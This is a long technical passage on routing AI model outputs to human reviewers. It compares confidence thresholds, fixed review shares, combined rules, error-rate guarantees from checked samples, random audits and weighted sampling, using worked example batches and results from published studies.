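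*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this on school science questions with two small models. It used equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions to set a cut-off meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 10%, then applied the cut-off to a mix in which half the questions were hard. The error rate went over the limit in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 11% and 9% when the mix was unchanged.

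The experiment defined "hard" by the same scores that the cut-off used, so the failure could have been a result of that definition. When a different model's scores defined difficulty, the two models still went over the limit in 31% and 36% of trials. Separate cut-offs for each level of difficulty reduced this to 2%. An office could use separate cut-offs only if it could tell which questions were hard before review.

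### Scores that shift

Batches D and E contain the same documents and the same errors as batch A. Only the labels' scores differ, as they might after a software update. The fixed-percentage rule uses only the order of the scores, which is the same in all three batches, so its results don't change. The threshold rule flags all 1,000 labels in batch D to find 48 errors. In batch E it flags nothing, so all 48 errors are released without review. Batch E is probably the more dangerous of the two, because staff would notice a queue of 1,000 within the hour but could take an empty queue as a sign that the labels were correct.

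The harm from a shift in scores depends on how many scores lie near the cut-off. If the scores in batch A had dropped by 0.17 instead of 0.20, the 900 safest labels would have been at 0.81 and the rule would have flagged the same 100 as before. If the scores were spread more evenly, the queue would grow gradually as they fell, instead of all at once.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a London trial with a result like batch D. The trial ran Google's system silently alongside the usual readers at two screening services, with cut-offs set on scans from several years earlier. The system flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. The system flags suspected cancer rather than doubt about a label, but the cut-off works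 the same way. It ranked cases about as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both the old data and the new.

The team could not wait for cancer outcomes, so it used the flag rate to choose new cut-offs, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Resetting a cut-off until the flag rate looks right amounts to occasionally applying a fixed-percentage rule, and it has the same weakness: on batch B, it would have thrown out 400 doubtful labels. The London data also reflected more than shifted scores. Kelly and colleagues list newer X-ray machines, stricter human readers and a different mix of cases among the likely causes.

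Equipment alone can change scores a good deal. In the older scans, the software flagged 10.9% of women imaged on one newer machine and 6.3% of those imaged on its predecessor. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports that, in another set-up with three machines, giving each machine its own cut-off reduced the number of flagged mammograms by nearly a third.

A cut-off can also be wrong for new material from the first day. In one of the science-question experiments, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 28.8% of the questions with a cut-off set on a much harder exam, compared with 69.5% with a cut-off set on science questions. Two other models accepted none, which is equivalent to sending every output to human review.

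### Confident errors

In batch F, 90 of the 900 labels at 0.98 are wrong instead of 18. This could happen if a form changed and the software read the wrong box every time but still gave those labels a score of 0.98. The scores are the same as in batch A, so both rules flag the same 100 labels, catch 30 errors and miss 90.

The next 100 reviews would come from the top band and catch about 10 errors, so reviewing more predictions would help only slowly. In principle, 100 reviews could catch 83% of the 120 errors, but the rules catch 25%, so lack of capacity is not the main problem.

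Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 image models on satellite images with added artificial cloud, sensor noise or blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% under moderately heavy cloud and 15% under the heaviest. They set aside the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence, as an office would for review, and measured how much more accurate the rest were. The gain shrank towards zero as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident models it became slightly negative.

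Some of that decline is arithmetic. At 84% accuracy, setting aside 10% of the predictions, all of them wrong, would raise the accuracy of the rest to 93.3%. At 15% accuracy, doing the same would raise it only to 16.7%. A shrinking gain is therefore weak evidence that the scores have become worse. A negative gain is stronger evidence, as is the rise in the paper's measure of how far the confidence ranking falls short of a perfect one, from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 under moderately heavy cloud. Recalibrating the scores on clean images did not help with cloudy ones.

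### Warning signals

Without checking any labels, an office can track the share of labels flagged for review under a threshold, or the implied cut-off under a fixed percentage. The implied cut-off is the highest confidence among the flagged labels.

| Batch | Review share under the threshold | Confidence of the last label flagged under the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 10% | 0.75 |
| B (harder inputs) | 50% | 0.50 |
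| C (easier inputs) | 5% | 0.98 |
| D (scores lowered) | 100% | 0.55 |
| E (scores raised) | 0% | 0.90 |
| F (confident errors) | 10% | 0.75 |

The review share and the implied cut-off are both worth monitoring because they change in every unusual batch except F. However, neither is enough to identify the cause. Harder inputs (batch B) and lowered scores (batch D) both raise the review share and lower the implied cut-off, but the right response is more reviewers for B and a new cut-off for D. Easier inputs and raised scores are equally hard to tell apart. The size of the change doesn't help, since either cause can be mild or severe.

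Hospitals had this problem in the spring of 2020. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The alert threshold stayed the same, but the share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% between three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases and three weeks after. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported that there were too many.

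Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That can explain only part of the rise. Even if none of the missing patients would have had an alert, the same 953 daily alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would have been 14%. But the number of alerts rose to 1,363. The extra alerts could have come from patients who were in real danger, as in batch B, or from the model's errors on a new disease, as in batch D. The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell which from its counts.

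Guessing the cause of a change in the data can be worse than ignoring the change. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) used a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. Customers' recorded activity can fall because they listen less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault replaces their activity with zeros, which is no evidence of whether they will leave. The researchers simulated both cases and estimated the model's F1 score with two methods, one that assumes the customers changed and one that assumes the records did.

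| What really changed | Error if the method assumes customers changed | Error if the method assumes records changed | Error if the office assumes no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| The records | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but the office would have been better off keeping its old estimate when the assumption was wrong. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the data pipeline, for instance by recording failed database joins, because the customer data alone are not enough to identify the cause.

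Better analysis of the scores alone does not remove this difficulty. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, estimate the error rate as the share of outputs below a suitable confidence level. In their tests, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. They also prove that any such method depends on assumptions about what kind of change has occurred. Their method treats a fall in confidence as a rise in errors, which is right for batch B and wrong for batch D. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a related problem. If the change can be of any kind, old labels and new unlabelled inputs are not enough, and someone has to check a sample of the new outputs.

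The identity between catch rate and queue yield offers another tempting shortcut. Rearranged, it gives

error rate = review share × queue yield ÷ catch rate

*SCARCE* (2026), a paper on estimating how often rare failures occur, uses this formula with a queue yield and catch rate measured once on labelled examples. It states that the result is exact if those two rates stay the same in the new data. An office that used batch A's queue yield of 30% and catch rate of 62.5% would multiply each day's review share by 0.48 to estimate the error rate. It would estimate 24% for batch B (the true rate is 18.5%), 48% for batch D (the true rate is 4.8%) and 4.8% for batch F (the true rate is 12%).

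The number of errors reviewers find is more informative than the number of labels they review. Under the fixed-percentage rule, the 100 labels flagged in each of batches B and D have an average confidence of 0.50. If the scores are still calibrated as before, about 50 of those labels should be wrong in each batch. Reviewers find 50 errors in batch B but only 30 in batch D, which suggests that batch D's scores were lowered. This comparison misses the problem in batch F, because its flagged labels are exactly as accurate as those in batch A. Only a check of unflagged labels, such as a random audit, would reveal that problem.

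Another signal that is easy to compute is the mix of categories that the model predicts. The scores can stay the same while that mix changes, for example when one kind of document becomes ten times as common as another. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, simulated such changes with news articles and compared how often the model predicted each category in each run of 50 items with that category's usual frequency. This test detected 95% to 99% of the changes that monitors of confidence and of the input text had missed. Such an alarm shows that the incoming items have changed, but not whether the model makes more mistakes.

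### Spreading reviews across batches

Suppose batches A, B and C arrive on three days and the staff can do 300 reviews in all. Reviewing 10% of each batch catches 30 + 50 + 16, or 96, of the 267 errors. This uses 50 reviews on labels with 0.98 confidence in batch C, while 100 labels with 0.50 confidence in batch B go out unchecked. By the exchange argument, the office should move those 50 reviews to the unchecked labels in batch B, which would catch 24 more errors.

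After all such moves, a single cut-off applies across the three batches. The office reviews all 230 labels at 0.50 and a random 70 of the 420 at 0.75. It catches about 132 errors (115 + 17.5), which is 38% more with the same number of reviews. About 250 of the 300 reviews go to batch B.

This gain comes with a delay. Staff who can read 100 labels a day would need two and a half days to finish batch B. The office would also have to hold all three batches before deciding which labels to review, or know roughly what mix to expect. That may be easy for records that can wait a week, but card payments cannot be held that long, so a fraud team may have to accept a lower catch rate on its worst days.

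A common cut-off also requires scores that mean the same thing in every batch. If every score in batch A were 0.50 lower, its 900 safest labels would be at 0.48, just below the riskiest labels in batch B. With 200 reviews across both batches, a common cut-off would use all of them on batch A and catch 32 errors, while reviewing 10% of each batch would catch 80. A fixed percentage per batch wastes effort when some batches are harder than others, but it prevents one batch with odd scores from taking every review.

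### A threshold with a minimum and a maximum

An office can combine the rules. It flags every label with confidence below 0.80, as before. If it flags less than 5% of the batch, it adds the next most uncertain labels until it reaches 5%. If it flags more than 20%, it keeps only the most uncertain 20% of the batch.

| Batch | Flagged | Caught | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 100 | 30 | 70 | 18 |
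| B (harder inputs) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 85 |
| C (easier inputs) | 50 | 15 | 35 | 19 |
| D (scores lowered) | 200 | 32 | 168 | 16 |
| E (scores raised) | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 30.5 |
| F (confident errors) | 100 | 30 | 70 | 90 |

The combined rule avoids both failures of the pure threshold. It requires 200 reviews on batch D instead of 1,000, and on batch E it lets reviewers catch 17.5 errors instead of none. But on batch B, the maximum saves 300 reviews and lets through 75 more errors.

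Compared with the fixed 10%, it catches twice as many errors on batch B. On the easy batch C, it requires half as many reviews but misses one more error. It does worse when scores shift. On batch D it requires 100 more reviews but catches only two more errors, and on batch E it catches 12.5 fewer. On batch F all three rules miss 90 errors.

Over the six batches, the threshold uses 1,750 reviews and misses 185 errors, the fixed 10% uses 600 and misses 297, and the combined rule uses 700 and misses 258.5. With the same 700 reviews, spread evenly across the batches, the fixed-percentage rule would catch about 197 errors, compared with 224.5 for the combined rule. The combined rule's whole advantage comes from batch B, so it would disappear in an office that rarely gets hard batches and often gets software updates. The totals are not a general ranking of the rules, because they count each of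 the six situations once, and real situations are not equally common.

The maximum works this well only if the office can see the whole batch before it chooses. If labels arrive one at a time and reviewers stop after the first 200 below the threshold, they read an arbitrary 200 of the 500 in batch B and catch 70 errors instead of 100. On batch D they catch about 10 instead of 32.

An office could in principle adjust its cut-off continuously instead of using fixed limits. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) analyses a team of reviewers with a queue of waiting cases and an AI model whose reliability changes over time. Under the best policy, the office sends fewer cases to people as the backlog grows and more when the model becomes less reliable. A maximum share is a crude version of the first adjustment. The second is harder to apply because the analysis assumes that the manager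 always knows how reliable the model is, but an office that sees only the model's scores can't tell batch B from batch D.

Wang and Rachev also show that there is a limit beyond which no policy can meet a safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. The same happens in the example if every batch is like B and the office checks every label below 0.80 with staff for only 200 reviews per batch. The backlog would then grow by 300 labels per batch, and the office would have to hire reviewers, improve the model or accept a higher error rate.

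## Estimating the error rate and setting the cut-off from checked outputs

Batches A and F in the worked calculation have identical scores, but A contains 48 wrong labels and F contains 120. Neither rule can detect this difference. Whether that matters depends on whether the office wants to limit the amount of review or the errors, since limiting errors requires much more information.

### What each rule needs

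An office can review 10% of its outputs using only scores, without knowing which outputs were wrong. The scores can come from the batch itself or, if the office has to set the cut-off in advance, from past outputs.

The past scores are only a sample, so the cut-off may flag more than 10% of future outputs. Shekhar, Ghavamzadeh and Javidi (2019), in *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate*, work out a margin for this. They use labelled examples to estimate how doubtful each case is, then *m* unlabelled examples to choose the cut-off. With probability at least 1 − 1/*m*, the share flagged in the sample is within

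√(72 × log(4*m*) ÷ *m*)

of the true share, for every possible cut-off at once (the logarithm is natural). An office with a 10% limit would pick a cut-off that flags 10% of the sample minus this margin. With 10,000 scores the margin is 27.6 percentage points, so the office could flag nothing. It needs about 92,000 scores before the margin drops below 10 points. The formula is there to make a proof work, and a sharper standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, gives a margin of 2.2 points for the same 10,000 scores.

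Scores alone can't set a limit on errors, however many there are. Batches A and F have the same scores, so any procedure that uses only scores must choose the same cut-off for both. If it flags labels below 0.80, unflagged wrong labels make up 1.8% of all labels in A and 9% in F. To keep that figure below 5%, someone has to check a sample.

### Estimates that use only scores

If scores are calibrated, adding up one minus the confidence for every output in a batch gives the expected number of errors, and the average gives the expected error rate. This is Chow's calculation of released errors for the case where the system rejects nothing. For batch A, the sum is 48, which is correct.

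Garg and colleagues compare average confidence with their own estimate, which is the share of outputs below a certain confidence level. They choose the level so that, on old labelled data, this share equals the known error rate. In batch A, 48 labels have to fall below the level, so it is set at 0.75. 80 labels have exactly that confidence, and 35% of them count as below the level. The table shows the results of both methods for all six batches.

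| Batch | Wrong labels | Sum of one minus confidence | Labels below the learned level |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (ordinary) | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| B (harder inputs) | 185 | 185 | 305 |
| C (easier inputs) | 34 | 34 | 24 |
| D (scores lowered) | 48 | 248 | 100 |
| E (scores raised) | 48 | 20 | 0 |
| F (confident errors) | 120 | 48 | 48 |

The sum is exact for the first three batches, where the scores are still calibrated, and badly wrong for the other three. The learned level gives a better estimate on batch D, but only by luck. The scores of the 900 safest labels fell by 0.20 to 0.78, just above the level. If they had fallen by 0.24, the estimate would have been 1,000 errors.

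An example with only three distinct scores is an unfair test of the learned level, which did much better on real data. After recalibrating the scores on the old data, Garg and colleagues measured how far each estimate of accuracy was from the true accuracy. On new versions of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the estimate from average confidence was off by 6.0 percentage points and the one from the learned level by 0.8. On satellite images, the errors were 12.8 and 2.7 points.

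The results were worse when the new photographs showed varieties of object that were missing from the training data. Across four such tests, estimates based on average confidence were off by 22 to 30 points, and those based on the learned level were off by 7 to 18. An office with an error rate near 5% could not use an estimate that is 18 points off, and it would most want a good estimate when the material is unfamiliar.

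### Choosing a cut-off with a guarantee

With a sample of checked outputs, an office can choose a cut-off that keeps errors below a target with known confidence. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give a method with these steps:

1. People check a random sample of outputs, whatever their scores.
2. For each candidate cut-off, the office counts the wrong labels in the sample that would have gone out unreviewed, and divides by the size of the whole sample.
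3. It adds a margin for sampling error. The result is an upper confidence bound, which is below the true rate at most 5% of the time.
4. Starting from the strictest cut-off, it loosens the cut-off for as long as the bound stays within the target.

Suppose the target is 5% and the office has a large collection with the same mix as batch A. It checks 500 outputs, and the sample happens to match the collection exactly, with 9 errors among 450 labels at 0.98, 10 among 40 at 0.75 and 5 among 10 at 0.50. A common approximate bound is

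rate + 1.645 × √(rate × (1 − rate) ÷ number of checks)

| Labels the office reviews | Review share | Errors released, as a share of all outputs | Bound with 500 checks | Bound with 2,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those below 0.80 | 10% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Those below 0.60 | 2% | 3.8% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| None | 0% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 5.6% |

With 500 checks, the office has to review everything below 0.80. With 2,000, it needs to review only the labels at 0.50. Only 4.8% of the labels are wrong, so the office could release the whole collection without review, but it would need about 31,000 checks to establish that. For a small collection, the extra checks would take more work than the reviews they save.

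In a collection like batch F, wrong labels with a score of 0.98 would alone make up 9% of all outputs, so no cut-off would pass and people would have to review everything. Bad scores therefore increase the number of outputs people must review, but the guarantee still holds.

Candès and colleagues show that the office has at most a 5% chance of accepting a cut-off whose true error rate exceeds the target, however many cut-offs it tests. To accept any such cut-off, the office must accept the first one it reaches going from strict to loose. It does so only if the bound there is below the true rate, which happens at most 5% of the time. The argument works because loosening the cut-off can only add to the number of released errors.

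The choice of bound matters a lot in practice. The approximate formula above is reliable only for large samples. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a sample of any size, but with 500 checks it adds 5.5 percentage points to every estimate, so no cut-off could meet a 5% target even if the sample contained no errors. Candès and colleagues mostly use a newer bound based on betting. It rules out an error rate if someone betting against that rate, one checked output at a time, would have multiplied their stake by a set amount.

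They tested the method on texts that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had labelled with a stated confidence. The table compares the method with two fixed cut-offs. Each cell gives the share of labels released without review, then the number of those labels that were wrong as a share of all texts. For the fitted cut-off, 95% of 1,000 runs had an error share no higher than the one shown.

| Task | Review at 10% uncertainty or more | Review at 5% uncertainty or more | Cut-off fitted to a 5% target |
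|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on global warming | 62.51% released, 10.13% wrong | 25.10% released, 0.83% wrong | 28.09% released, 4.57% wrong |
| Misinformation | 50.44% released, 7.07% wrong | 2.65% released, 0.10% wrong | 18.12% released, 3.80% wrong |
| Media bias | 17.76% released, 2.95% wrong | 8.35% released, 1.10% wrong | 13.79% released, 4.10% wrong |

With the same model, the seemingly cautious 10% cut-off missed the target badly on one task and met it easily on another. On media bias, it released more labels than the fitted cut-off, with fewer errors. Knowing this beforehand would have required checking some of the articles.

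### Two cut-offs and three sources of labels

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends these steps to a system with a fast language model, a slower model that reasons at length, and people. Inputs with low uncertainty go to the fast model, those in the middle to the slower one, and the rest to a person. The office computes a bound for every pair of cut-offs and picks the cheapest pair that meets the target.

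One of their tests used 500 mathematics problems, 300 to set the cut-offs and 200 to measure the result, with a target of 5% errors at 95% confidence. Over 100 repetitions, the average error rate was 4.00%, and the cost was 78.51% lower than if people had answered every problem. Leaving out the slower model reduced the saving to 70.85%. Across five sets of problems, the average error rate ranged from 3.25% to 4.48%, and the saving from 46% to 86%.

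The savings depend on how human effort is counted. Zeng and colleagues counted each human answer as 32,768 tokens of model output, the longest answer a model could give. The mathematics problems were also not a hard test, because the slower model alone was wrong on only 4.0% of them and would have met the target without human help.

The error varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.71 points, so some runs must have gone over 5%. The guarantee covers the underlying error rate, not the result on 200 particular problems, so those runs don't show that it failed. At a true rate of 4%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. However, Zeng and colleagues report that, with the approximate bound, the 95th percentile of the error across runs was occasionally above the target.

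The proof is less secure for two cut-offs than for one. It arranges the pairs of cut-offs in a single sequence, but a later pair can let through more errors than an earlier one, so the argument that only one bound matters doesn't directly apply. Correcting for the number of pairs tested would fix this but require more review.

### Guarantees for released labels only

The target error rate in these methods is a share of all outputs, including those that people have corrected. Someone who uses only the released labels may care more about the error rate among those labels, which can be much higher. In the global warming task, the 10% cut-off left errors in 10.13% of all texts but 16.2% of the released labels.

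Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, aim at this second rate. They need a different argument because the error rate among released labels can fall as well as rise when the cut-off loosens. For each new label, their method computes roughly what fraction of the wrong labels in the checked sample had a lower uncertainty score. A small fraction means the new label looks safer than almost every known mistake.

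If the office releases all labels with a fraction of 0.20 or less, it should release about 20% of the new wrong labels. Suppose 10% of the checked outputs were wrong, and 600 of 1,000 new labels qualify. About 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 20 of those 600 labels should then be wrong, or 3.3%. The method releases the largest set for which this estimated error rate is within the target.

Huang and colleagues tested the method on MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions, using 1,000 checked answers and a target error rate of 10%. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, got 21.43% of the questions wrong. The method released 72.43% of the model's answers, and on average 10.00% of those were wrong. On medical exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 40.35% of the time. The method released only 21.14% of that model's answers, and on average 9.94% of those were wrong.

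This guarantee holds only on average. In the MMLU test, 48.3% of single runs went over the 10% target, but nine in ten stayed below 11.44%. With only 10 checked answers, fewer runs went over (42.2%), but the level that nine in ten stayed below rose to 21.44%. More checking therefore makes overshoots smaller without making them rarer. An office that will run the method once and must not exceed 10% should set a lower target or use a method whose guarantee applies to most single runs.

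The limits of an average also show up with a very accurate model, which wrote correct programs for all but one of 164 coding tasks. Whenever a random sample of 100 tasks did not include the incorrect program, the method had no known mistakes to compare with and released all 64 remaining programs. The incorrect program was among them, so the error rate was 1.56%, above the 1% target.

Huang and colleagues also ran the method of Candès and colleagues on ImageNet photographs, aiming for errors to make up no more than 5% of all labels. Of the labels the method released, 12.94% were wrong. It still met the target because it released only about 37% of all labels, so these errors made up about 4.8% of the total.

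### Automatic labelling in rounds

In threshold-based auto-labelling, the model improves as labelling proceeds. People label a few examples, and a classifier trains on them. The system then uses a separate checked sample to set a confidence cut-off for each category, and accepts the predictions above it. People label some of the remaining examples, and the cycle repeats.

Vishwakarma, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Pearls from Pebbles*, use the lowest cut-off at which the estimated error rate plus a quarter of a standard deviation is within the target. This margin is a rule of thumb with no stated confidence level. In one round on small photographs, the classifier was right only 55% of the time and the target error rate was 5%. Using the classifier's own scores, the system accepted 2.9% of the labels, and 10% of those were wrong. Standard recalibration raised the accepted share to 4.9% and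 the error rate to 14%. The researchers then trained a second network to separate the classifier's correct predictions from its wrong ones. Using that network's scores, the system accepted 50% of the labels, and 3.4% of those were wrong.

A cut-off therefore helps little when the scores rank outputs badly, but even a weak classifier can be useful if its scores are good. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (2022) reaches the same conclusion about weak classifiers. It also derives how many checked examples a guarantee requires, and finds that the large number needed is a hidden drawback of auto-labeling systems that use thresholds.

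Working in rounds creates a further problem because each round removes the easiest examples, so the remaining ones no longer resemble the original sample. When Huang and colleagues used their own selection method in this cycle on images of handwritten digits, 5.61% of the accepted labels were wrong, against a target of 5%. The method of Vishwakarma and colleagues lowered the error rate to 3.45% but accepted 84% of the labels instead of 94%.

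### When new outputs differ from the sample

Candès and colleagues draw the checked sample from the same collection that the office will release. Only the draw is random, so their guarantee needs no assumption about the data. The methods of Zeng and colleagues and of Huang and colleagues set a cut-off on one sample and apply it to other outputs, which must come from the same source. Both teams point out that this requirement is met when an office takes a random sample from an archive and then labels the rest. Relying on it is much less safe when an office sets a cut-off in January and still uses it in June.

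Both teams tested a mild violation by setting cut-offs on ordinary photographs and applying them to photographs with altered brightness. In the test by Zeng and colleagues, which had a 5% error target, the error stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, while the saving fell from 41% under the mildest change to 21% under the strongest. In the other test, the model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 53%, and the error rate among released labels was about 11.7% against a target of 10%. The error rate exceeded the target even under the mildest change.

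These results are encouraging for changes that make a model less confident as well as less accurate, as in batch B. The brightness change seems to have been of this kind, since savings shrank as more photographs went to costlier sources. Neither test covers confident errors. If an office used 500 checks from batch A to set a cut-off for a 5% target, and the next batch was like F, the office would release errors in 9% of all outputs.

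### Why the review queue is a poor sample

The flagged outputs that reviewers already check are a poor labelled sample for estimating the error rate. The queue yield is 30% in both A and F, while the error rate is 4.8% in A and 12% in F.

Checking more labels from the queue can't show whether the present cut-off is strict enough, because that depends on the labels above it. After a year the office would know its queue yield very precisely but wouldn't have checked any labels with a confidence of 0.98. The queue does help the office judge whether to lower the cut-off. A quarter of the labels at 0.75 are wrong, so the office can work out what it would lose by releasing them.

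### Random audits

A random audit fills this gap. Suppose the office has people check a random 200 of the 900 unflagged labels in each batch. They should find about 4 errors in batch A and about 20 in batch F. Each audited label represents 4.5 unflagged ones, so the office would estimate 18 misses in A and 90 in F. Adding the 30 errors from the queue gives totals of 48 and 120, so the estimated catch rates are 62.5% in A and 25% in F.

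One audit gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 4 of 200 audited labels are wrong, a 95% interval for the error rate among unflagged labels runs from about 0.6% to 5%, or from 5 to 45 missed errors in the batch. If 20 are wrong, the interval runs from about 6% to 15%. The two intervals don't overlap, so the audit is large enough to distinguish A from F.

It also triples the day's work, from 100 labels to 300, and in batch A the extra 200 checks correct only four errors. An office can spread out the work by auditing 20 labels from each batch and adding up the results. In 100 audited labels, it would expect 2 errors over five batches like A and 10 over five like F. If it raised an alarm at six or more errors, it would do so by mistake in about 1.5% of runs like A and would detect about 94% of runs like F. However, it would have to wait several batches to collect enough labels.

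Unflagged labels may contain errors even if an audit finds none. If 1% of them were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random checks would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. So if reviewers find no errors in 300 checks, the office can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. At that rate, 100,000 released labels could still contain nearly 1,000 errors. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the error rate is 3 divided by the number of checks when none finds an error, so the office would need about 3,000 such checks to lower the limit to 0.1%.

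### Flagging at random, with higher chances for doubtful outputs

An office can also build the sampling into the review rule. It gives every label some chance of review, higher for more uncertain labels, and picks labels to review at random using those chances. When reviewers find a wrong label, the office counts it as one divided by its chance of review. An error that had a 4% chance of review counts as 25, because on average 24 others like it went unseen. The total is an unbiased estimate of the number of errors in the batch, meaning it is right on average over repeated draws, even if the uncertainty scores are poor.

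Every label must have some chance of being checked. Ordinary threshold and fixed-percentage rules break this condition because they give unflagged labels no chance, and weighting can't correct for errors that nobody could have found. A random audit is the simplest way to meet the condition. Flagged labels then have a 100% chance of being checked, and unflagged ones in the example above have a chance of 200 in 900.

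The office catches fewer errors when it uses some of its reviews to estimate the error rate. The table shows three ways to allocate about 100 reviews in batch A. In the last row, labels with confidence scores of 0.98, 0.75 and 0.50 have a 4%, 60% and 80% chance of being reviewed, respectively. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total of 48 errors.

| How the office spends 100 reviews | Errors caught, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
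|---|---|---|
| On the 100 least confident labels | 30 | No estimate possible |
| On the 80 least confident, plus 20 at random from the rest | 25.5 | 32 |
| On labels drawn with chances of 4%, 60% and 80% | 20.7 | 21 |

The weighted draw would catch nearly a third fewer errors than the fixed-percentage rule, and its estimate from one batch is still crude, with a standard error of 47 in batch F. But over ten batches, the estimated average would be 48 for batches like A, with a standard error of about 7, and 120 for batches like F, with a standard error of about 15. An office could use the weighted draw for a few weeks after a software update, when it knows least about its error rate, and then return to a rule that catches more errors.

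The same weights can also be used to set the guaranteed cut-off. Candès and colleagues allow any set of chances for choosing which outputs to check, and weight each error accordingly. Well-chosen chances can make the bound tighter, but Candès and colleagues consider equal chances reasonable in practice.

Weighted checks can also correct the estimate that uses only scores. The formula comes from research on statistical analysis with machine-made labels, and Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a version of it. Applied to error counts, it is

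estimated errors = sum of all uncertainty scores + sum over checked labels of (*w* − uncertainty score) ÷ chance of review

where *w* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one. The first sum is the label-free estimate, which was 48, 248 and 48 for batches A, D and F. The second sum averages 0, −200 and +72, which brings the totals to the true values of 48, 48 and 120. Inaccurate scores can make the result noisier, but they can't bias it.

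Wang and Li estimated regression coefficients, not error rates. They had three language models label three collections of text, then estimated the coefficients using either each model's probabilities for all categories or only its top category. When they corrected the estimates with human labels, the probabilities gave more accurate coefficients in all nine comparisons, reducing the error by 3.4% to 20.8% under the simpler of two correction methods. Without human labels, the probabilities were more accurate in only five.

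## Benchmark experiments with known answers

An office has to check a random sample of its released labels to estimate how many errors its rule misses. In a benchmark experiment, researchers already know the right answer to every item, so they can count the misses at any cut-off or review share and try several rules on the same outputs. Most of these experiments simulate review by replacing each flagged wrong label with the right one, which assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

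### Reviewing labels within a budget

Lin and colleagues tested review within a budget in their labelling system, ACT (Annotation with Critical Thinking). One model labels each item. A second model, or the same one with a different prompt, uses the item and its label to estimate the probability that the label is wrong. People then review some of the labels. The main experiments used GPT-4o for both labelling and error estimation on six datasets: three of images (everyday objects, clothes and 196 car models), two of tweets (emotion and irony) and one of yes/no questions about medical scans.

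The researchers compared three ways of choosing labels to review. If *e* is a label's estimated probability of error and *B* is the number of reviews, the rules are:

- **Proportional sampling** gives each label a chance of review equal to *B* × *e* ÷ (the sum of *e* over all labels).
- **Exponential weighting** gives it a chance of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(*e* − α))). This is an S-shaped curve, close to 0 well below α and close to 1 well above it, and β sets how steep it is.
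- **Thresholding** reviews every label for which *e* is at least τ, and no others.

Thresholding is a fixed-percentage rule here, because Lin and colleagues set τ where the budget runs out. They set α the same way, so none of the three rules uses a cut-off fixed in advance.

In the earlier example of ten documents with known error probabilities, thresholding with two reviews picks the labels with a 50% and a 40% chance of being wrong, and catches 0.9 of the 1.5 expected errors. Proportional sampling gives those two labels only a 67% and a 53% chance of review, uses the rest of its reviews on labels less likely to be wrong, and catches 0.65 errors on average.

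Lin and colleagues found that the choice of rule made little difference to review efficiency. They measured efficiency as the catch rate averaged over every review share from 0% to 100%, and this average can hide a difference at the small shares that offices use.

The same measure shows how well the second model ranked the labels. On the car images, the average catch rate was 60.6% when GPT-4o checked its own labels and 70.9% when Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, checked them. By the identity Gulati and Wunder prove, those rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.62 and 0.73. The best checker was usually a different model from the labeller. Lin and colleagues recommend testing several models on a small labelled sample, then using the most accurate as the labeller and the runner-up as the checker.

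### Why the selection rule mattered for training

The rules' results differed much more when Lin and colleagues used the reviewed labels to train a new, smaller model. The table shows that model's test accuracy in percent.

| Collection | Review share | All labels from people | All labels from GPT-4o | Proportional | Exponential | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 11.52 | 88.66 | 81.55 | 64.70 | 87.73 | 87.95 |
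| Clothes | 21.81 | 93.01 | 82.86 | 69.27 | 89.73 | 89.16 |
| Cars | 9.56 | 87.88 | 83.68 | 11.54 | 86.19 | 86.00 |
| Emotion | 17.98 | 81.82 | 78.96 | 79.87 | 81.44 | 81.41 |
| Irony | 33.79 | 70.18 | 60.71 | 65.66 | 68.49 | 68.21 |
| Medical scans | 30.15 | 67.81 | 61.03 | 62.55 | 67.73 | 67.02 |

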